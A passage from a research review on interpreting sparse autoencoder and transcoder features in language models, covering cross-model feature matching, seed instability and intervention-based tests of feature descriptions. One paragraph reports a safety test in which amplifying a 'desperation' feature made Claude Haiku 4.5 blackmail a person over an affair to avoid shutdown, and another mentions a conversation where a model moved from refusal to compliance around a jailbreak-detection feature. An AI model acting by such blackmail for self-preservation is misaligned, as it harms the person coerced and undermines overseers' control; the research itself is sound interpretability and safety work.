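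Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did without anchors. Their method, vec2vec, translates text embeddings from one model's space to another's, after training on a million embeddings from each model that come from different texts. It learns a translation that meets three main conditions:

- A second network can't distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
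- Translating a vector there and back returns the original.
- Pairs of texts are as similar after translation as real pairs in the new space.

Jha and colleagues translated text embeddings between models with different architectures. The nearest of 8,192 candidates to a translated embedding came from the right text 82% to 100% of the time, but this fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records, which were unlike the training texts. Training was unstable, so they kept the best of several attempts. Accuracy was 81% when they had 50,000 embeddings from one of the models, but 1% when they had only 10,000. A dictionary of 16,384 features may therefore contain too few vectors for this method to work without anchors.

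### Do features in different models have similar relations?

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied features directly. They ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. Only then did they compare the relations between decoder vectors in the two models. They used two measures:

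- SVCCA finds combinations of dimensions in each space that vary together across the pairs.
- RSA correlates the distances between features in one model with those in the other, much as Laakso and Cottrell did for inputs.

For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, compared with about 0.0004 for random pairs. The distances between features therefore agree far more than they would by chance, but not closely. A program like ABSURDIST, which failed when distances changed slightly, would probably need many anchors to match these features.

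These scores describe the easier cases, because Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top token in common, and features that several others had matched. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. The results also varied by subject. In two small Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings. In two Gemma models, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, against 0.17 for random pairings, a difference that could be due to chance.

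Some of the difference between models is only a difference in orientation. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, applied an SAE trained on one Pythia-70M model to eight others that differed only by random seed. At most layers, the reconstruction was worse than using the average activation every time. After McCann rotated each model's activations to line up with the original's, the SAE accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. A rotation changes every vector but no dot product, so virtual weights would survive it:

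(Rd) · (Re) = d · e

where R is the rotation. But McCann's test is weak evidence about individual features, because the SAE accounted for 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations.

### Dictionaries that differ only by seed

Features can fail to match even when both dictionaries describe the same model. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

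Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries, and 30% were shared for SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in another dictionary responded to characters inside longer words.

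Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappears. They trained 96 SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. A feature with matches in 76 of them has a reappearance rate of 76 / 95 = 0.8. The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

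| SAE type | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK, which keeps the 64 most active features | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Unstable features fired less often and had little effect on the model's predictions. Their labels mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. Longer training at first reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAE, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

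The unstable features of different SAEs filled much the same subspace, so they weren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data containing 100 true features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane contains so many directions that different sets of them can reconstruct the data. If a feature has no individual match, a researcher can look for a group of features that covers the same subspace.

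Stability also provides a check that labels don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but automatic labels could still score well. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that decoder similarity across seeds can be within 1.5% of its value for random dictionaries even when reconstruction appears to have converged. Researchers should therefore compare any match rate with the rate for random directions.

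### The relations depend on the units

Seed dependence is a particular problem for relational descriptions because the neighbors have to reappear as well as the feature. If each feature had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all three features in the bracket theory would reappear in only 0.75³ ≈ 42% of dictionaries, and a feature and its four neighbors would all reappear in about 24%. If the chance were 95%, all three features in the bracket theory would reappear in 86%. Real features don't reappear independently, but the calculation suggests relying on token anchors and stable neighbors.

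Stable units may exist even if a single dictionary finds only some of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, with only a few active on each input. They prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of these features thoroughly enough, no other exact dictionary can use fewer features per input. Under the same condition, any dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many on some inputs.

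Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But if they later had to describe a tree by itself, they would also need a word such as "nosidewalk", so the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" would work better.

In practice, dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature. The theory predicts that a dictionary will recover the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, at most 15% matched.

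One feature in a 4,096-feature SAE was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. The largest SAE had separate features for these subjects. A relational description of the original feature would combine the neighbors of these separate features, so it would not match any of the separate features well.

The theory doesn't solve the problem that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features. Peng and colleagues varied the size and the training data, and many features still had no match. Their results are what we would expect if atomic features exist, but the shared directions could have other explanations. A researcher can train larger dictionaries with several seeds and build descriptions from the features that recur.

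Another solution is to use neurons, which don't depend on training a dictionary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, so the neuron circuits were about as small as the SAE circuits. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs partly because they used the MLP's output, where the output matrix has already mixed the neurons. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

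This fits Cammarata's case for neurons and Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons also have no error nodes, so a researcher can trace their causes further back. But the test covered simple sentences, and a small circuit can still contain neurons that are hard to interpret. Using neurons removes the differences between dictionaries of one model, but a neuron's number is meaningless in another model, where several neurons may share its function.

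### What a failed match means

A search may find no match because the description is bad, because the dictionary is unstable, or because the models really differ. A researcher can distinguish these by repeating the search under easier conditions:

| Where the search fails | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In the original dictionary, when the researcher measures the relations on new text | The description is bad |
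| In many dictionaries trained on the original model with other seeds | The feature or its neighbors are unstable |
| Only in dictionaries trained on the other model | The models differ |

The last conclusion requires several dictionaries for each model. Suppose the search finds the feature in 90% of the original model's dictionaries. If the feature were equally stable in the other model, three independent dictionaries would all lack it only 0.1% of the time. Failing to find it in a single dictionary would be much weaker evidence, since that would happen 10% of the time.

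Even if no matching feature is found, the other model may contain the same information in a different form. To check, the researcher can train a linear probe on the other model's activations to predict when the original feature fires. If the probe succeeds, the model has the information but its dictionaries have no separate feature for it. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information or represent it in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

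The search can also find a feature that fires on the right inputs but has different causes. Suppose another model has a feature that is active on the same sums as Claude 3.5 Haiku's "6 + 9" feature, but gets no input from features for numbers ending in 6 or 9. Pairing features by activation would match the two, but comparing their relations to other features would reveal the different causes, which would be evidence that the two models add numbers differently.

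## Testing the description by what it predicts

To test a description of a feature, researchers have to use it to predict something they haven't measured. A description may fit only one feature, and even lead to a match in another model, but still only restate existing measurements. A relational description predicts when the feature is active and, if a researcher suppresses it, which other features change and how the model's output changes.

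### Predictions, refutations and controls

The bracket theory makes all three kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | What would refute it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| In new text, z is active between "(" and ")" | z is active about as often outside brackets | Ordinary text chosen at random |
| Suppressing x weakens z | z doesn't weaken, or suppressing the control weakens it as much | A random feature that is active on the same token |
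| Suppressing z lowers the score of ")" | The score doesn't fall, or suppressing the control lowers it as much | A feature with similar top examples and output tokens |

Suppressing almost any feature disturbs the model a little, so researchers need to suppress a random feature as well to measure how much change to expect from disturbance alone. But even a description that said only "something to do with brackets" would pass this comparison. To find out whether the relations add anything to an ordinary label, researchers also need to suppress a control feature that has the same label but different relations.

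*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework for scoring feature descriptions, takes its comparison text from a natural dataset. Asking a language model to write text that avoids a concept could produce unnatural examples, because mentioning the concept in the prompt may influence what the model writes.

An SAE's reconstruction differs from the original activations even before anyone edits a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each intervention with a run in which the SAE encodes and decodes the activations without editing any feature. A feature could also stand out just because researchers turned it up further than the others. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared a feature with two random ones, they therefore chose strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount for each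 feature.

Predictions about inhibition are especially useful because top activating examples rarely suggest them. If y keeps z off after a closing bracket, suppressing y there should turn z on, and the model should become more likely to write a second ")". If z stays off, either y doesn't inhibit it or something else also keeps it off.

Researchers can also combine predictions about timing and effect. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions a study by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen of whether language models plan rhyming words in advance. Hanna and Ameisen required a feature both to predict the word before the model produced it and to have a causal effect on that word. A feature that met only the first condition might just be correlated with the rhyme.

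### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, Goel and colleagues tested whether a feature's downstream connections predict its effect on a model's answers. They asked a model to name the color of grass in one word. Several cross-layer transcoder features for green were active on the prompt, and two looked almost identical. Both were active on the same token, came from similar middle layers, promoted words for green, and had top examples about the color green in computer code.

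Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Suppressing feature A left the answer unchanged.

The researchers then listed the later features that each feature influenced, ranked by TWERA, which combines virtual weights with co-activation. Feature A fed into features for hex color codes, which are six characters long and specify colors on web pages. One of these features predicted the next digits of a code, and another detected settings such as "success: #6dbe5b". Feature B fed into features for naming colors in various languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

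The description suggested a new prediction that feature A should matter when the answer is a hex code. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

The hex result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers used the connections to choose the prompt. On the grass prompt, they looked for an explanation after they already knew which feature had an effect. But they don't report what happened when they suppressed feature B on the hex prompt. If that also changed the answer, feature B might be a general feature for green and feature A a specialized one, instead of each having a separate function.

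They give a similar example with the question "What is the color of a sapphire?" Three features seemed to be about blue. One was connected to a range of colors, and another to ways of writing colors as mixtures of red, green and blue. Only the third was consistently connected to naming the color blue, and only suppressing that one changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

### Ranking features that look alike

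To test the method more widely, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features. The features in each group looked similar, but only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. The order of a list can affect a model's choice, so they placed the correct feature in each position twice.

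They scored each ranking by

normalized rank = (rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

The score is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last. In a group of five, third place scores (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5, which is also the average score for random guessing.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
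| Top examples and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding output tokens to the examples improved the score by only 0.011, while adding downstream features improved it by 0.076. A feature's output tokens reflect only its direct effect on the output, whereas its downstream features also give some idea of its indirect effects. In these examples, the indirect effects seem to have distinguished the features.

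Even so, the gain was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.457 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.8, and 0.355 to about 2.4. With all the information, Opus still ranked between one and two wrong features above the right one on average.

The sample was also small. Each kind of information had between 60 and 100 rankings, but they covered only ten groups, and rankings of the same group aren't independent. If Opus had ranked each group at random once and repeated that ranking every time, the average score over ten groups would typically have differed from 0.5 by 0.11 to 0.13. The best score was 0.145 below 0.5, which isn't much further. Comparing the rows is somewhat more reliable because they all cover the same groups, but one or two unusual groups could still account for much of the gain.

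The researchers also chose the groups so that examples and output tokens would be little help in finding the correct answer. The score of 0.457 therefore doesn't measure how well top examples work for ordinary features, and downstream features may add less when the examples are already informative. Every group also had exactly one correct answer, but in practice several candidates or none might affect the output.

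A useful control would be to give Opus the downstream features of a different candidate in the group. If the score improved just as much, the gain would have come from the extra text, not the connections. Goel and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and compare them to something a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

They also tried the method on a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to use the information. The researchers had found several features related to desperation. Most were connected to features for discussing desperation, but one had connections that suggested acting on it. Amplifying that feature made the model blackmail the person, and amplifying the others did not. This is a clear success for the method,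 but it is a single case. It also shows only that amplifying the feature can cause blackmail, and the feature may play no part in the model's normal behavior.

### How well attribution graphs predict interventions

Attribution graphs give many more predictions, since every edge implies that changing one feature will change another. But some are almost certain to succeed. Suppose a graph has a chain from feature P to Q to R and then to an output token. Q's input is a weighted sum that includes P's contribution. If researchers keep the attention patterns fixed, suppressing P will almost inevitably lower Q, because the test uses the same weights as the graph. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed". The predictions for R and the output token are a harder test, because the original model may respond to the change in ways that the transcoder doesn't reproduce.

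To measure how often such predictions succeed, they suppressed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They then compared each feature's predicted influence on each later feature, including influence through indirect paths, with the actual change in the later feature's activation. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Features with a large predicted influence usually had a large effect, though there were many exceptions. The comparison didn't include whether a feature's activation rose or fell, so it can't confirm that the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

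A feature's influence also predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. This agrees with the finding that downstream features help predict steering.

In another experiment, the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model that the graph describes. They then compared how the two models' internal states changed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together: if two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, the squared distance between them is

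1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

times the squared length of either one.

With each further layer, the direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the replacement model keeps the normalization factors fixed, while the original model recalculates them and so limits how large a change can become. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. A description based on these graphs should therefore make specific predictions for the next few layers and only rough ones for later layers.

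But many interventions on whole supernodes had the expected effects on the output, as in the addition example. These tests are easier to pass because they change several features at once and check only the general direction of the result. The researchers also tried different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

Setting a feature to zero often changed too little, so the experiments had to use a negative multiple of its original activation. On the acronym prompt that ends in "DAG", reversing the sign of a feature for saying "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output, while multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. That feature was the only one in its supernode, while a similar supernode for the letter "D" contained six. A strong intervention may be necessary when other features do the same job, but it also puts the model in a state it would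 never reach by itself. Researchers should apply the same strengths to the control features, and ideally choose those strengths in advance.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, tested edges between features that each describe a whole conversational turn. Their SAE takes the model's activations, averaged over a turn, as input. They built a graph for each of 300 conversations with this SAE and with each of two others, then tested the 40 strongest edges in each graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In each intervention, they added a small amount of the source feature's direction throughout its turn and measured the change in the target feature's input.

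The target moved in the predicted direction in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The size of the change was harder to predict, especially in longer conversations. The agreement on direction is unsurprising, because the edge weights are estimates of how the target responds to a small change and the test covered only the strongest edges. The test doesn't show how reliable the weaker edges are.

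Image models have a similar problem. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares predicted effects with actual ones in the image model FLUX.1. When predicted effects were small or medium, pairs of features with similar predictions could differ in actual effect by a factor of ten or more. So a description that relies on a feature's weaker connections should be tested by intervention, even if the feature's strongest connections have already passed.

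### Why faithfulness scores are low

Researchers usually have a language model score the descriptions because there are thousands to check. *FADE* gives each description four scores. Clarity, responsiveness and purity measure how well the description predicts when the feature is active. Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature makes the model being studied write more about the concept described.

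To calculate faithfulness, Puri and colleagues have the model continue random pieces of text while they multiply the feature's activation by several different factors. A judge model then decides which continuations contain the concept. If R₀ is the share that contain it when the feature is set to zero, and R is the largest share for any of the factors, then

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

If R is smaller than R₀, the score is zero. Suppose a feature's description is "cooking", and 5% of continuations mention cooking when the feature is off. If the best factor raises this to 24%, the score is 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that some factor made every continuation mention cooking.

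Actual scores are low. Puri and colleagues found averages of 0.13 to 0.17 for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, using two sets of descriptions based on top examples, and about 0.01 to 0.03 for individual neurons. In a separate comparison on SAE features, descriptions based on output tokens scored 0.29, while those from three other methods scored 0.21. So the scores are low partly because descriptions of what activates a feature often fail to capture what it does.

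This can't be the whole explanation for transcoder features. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested descriptions from several methods in ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.15. Adding output tokens to the WeightLens descriptions made almost no difference. The researchers attribute the low scores to how transcoder features work. A transcoder feature, unlike a residual stream SAE feature, contributes only to an MLP block's output. Other features and layers often carry the same information, so changing one contribution rarely changes the text much.

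The low scores for neurons fit this explanation, because neurons also contribute only to an MLP's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern when a judge matched descriptions to steered text. Their best methods succeeded about 66% of the time for residual stream features but only 45% to 50% of the time for MLP features, compared with 33% for guessing.

A low score can therefore mean that the description is wrong or that the feature has little effect by itself. To tell which, a researcher can measure how much the output changes. If changing the feature alters the output much more than changing a random feature does, but not in the way the description predicts, the description is probably wrong. If the output hardly changes, the test provides little evidence about the description. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest changing groups of features, or whole circuits, instead of single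 features. This would suit relational descriptions, which often already identify features with the same role.

The faithfulness score is also a poor test for some features. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that it misses inhibition, because it counts only increases in a concept. If y's role is to stop the model from closing a bracket twice, turning y up should make some text rarer, and the score would be zero even if the description were perfect. The score also works poorly for features that compute an intermediate step. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the "6 + 9" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's answers spread over a range of about five numbers. A relational description could predict that the last digit would become unreliable, but not that the model would write more about sixes and nines.

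Scores can also be too high. Since the formula uses the best of several factors, random variation can raise the score of a feature that has no effect. *FADE* also doesn't check that the text still makes sense, so a model that repeated "cooking" endlessly could get the maximum score. Scoring the same description on a random feature would show how much of the score comes from chance, but it wouldn't correct for nonsensical text.

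### Tests that borrow other features' labels

A test can also depend on the interpretations it is supposed to check. Suppose a researcher describes feature 12 as a feature for opening brackets, predicts that it will raise feature 77, which is labeled "inside brackets", and finds that it does. If the label on feature 77 is wrong, the experiment still shows that feature 12 raises feature 77, but not that either has anything to do with brackets. Checking that label by looking at the features that feature 77 influences would raise the same problem, because their labels could also be wrong.

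Der and colleagues analyzed a 14-turn conversation in which a model first refused a user's requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. In the graph from the turn-averaged SAE, the nonsense traced back to a feature labeled as detecting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), and from there to features labeled as nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. In a graph from an ordinary SAE, it traced back to features labeled "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format. The researchers considered only the first explanation coherent. But this judgment relies on labels that a language model wrote from each feature's top examples. Wrong labels could produce a plausible story or make a correct account look puzzling.

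A better test would be to suppress the "jailbreak" feature and see whether the model stopped repeating itself. Anyone can check that by reading the output, whatever the feature's label is. The experiment with the two green features worked this way. Opus had to rely on interpretations of the downstream features to make its predictions, but the researchers judged those predictions by whether the answer changed. If the interpretations had been wrong, the predictions would probably have failed. So using labels to make a prediction is much less of a problem than using them to decide whether it came true.

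Predictions about inputs can be tested too. In another experiment, Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a set of standing instructions for a model) with 12 paragraphs on different subjects. They asked eight questions, each relevant to one paragraph. For example, "What is 347 multiplied by 28?" went with an instruction to solve math problems step by step. With all three SAEs, every question raised the relevant paragraph's share of the graph's influence compared with a neutral question. The increases were small, at 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points, but checking them didn't require interpreting any features. The experiment tests whether the graph traces influence to the right text, but not whether the original model would answer differently without the paragraph.

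In Ramsey's terms, such tests use only the old vocabulary, because the description's predictions are about tokens, however many unnamed features it contains. Researchers can also test relations between features without borrowing labels, as long as they refer to the features by index and measure their activations. For example, the claim that feature 12 raises feature 77 is about two activations. Researchers need evidence from the text only if they add that this is how the model keeps track of brackets.

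When a language model acts as the judge, the result also depends on how that model interprets the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini both to write descriptions and to match them to steered text, so the same misunderstanding could affect both steps. Puri and colleagues warn that a judge might treat an English-language feature as representing a general concept, but its counterpart in another language as specific to that language. They also compared GPT-4o mini's ratings with those of the larger GPT-4o. The two agreed on 93% of texts in which GPT-4o found no trace of the concept and 79% of those in which it found the concept clearly present, but on only 45% of those in between. Researchers can avoid such doubts by predicting something they can check without a judge, such as a particular answer or a change in one token's score.

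Testing a description by its predictions is difficult for features in the middle layers. Prediction errors grow by the time a feature's effect reaches the output, where it is easiest to read. The effect on the next layer is fairly predictable, but measuring it involves other unnamed features. A researcher can test such a feature in stages, checking each step on features identified only by index and the final result on output tokens. If suppressing x weakens z, and suppressing z lowers the score of ")", then suppressing x should lower that score too. If it doesn't, the description has probably left out another route that compensates for the loss of x.
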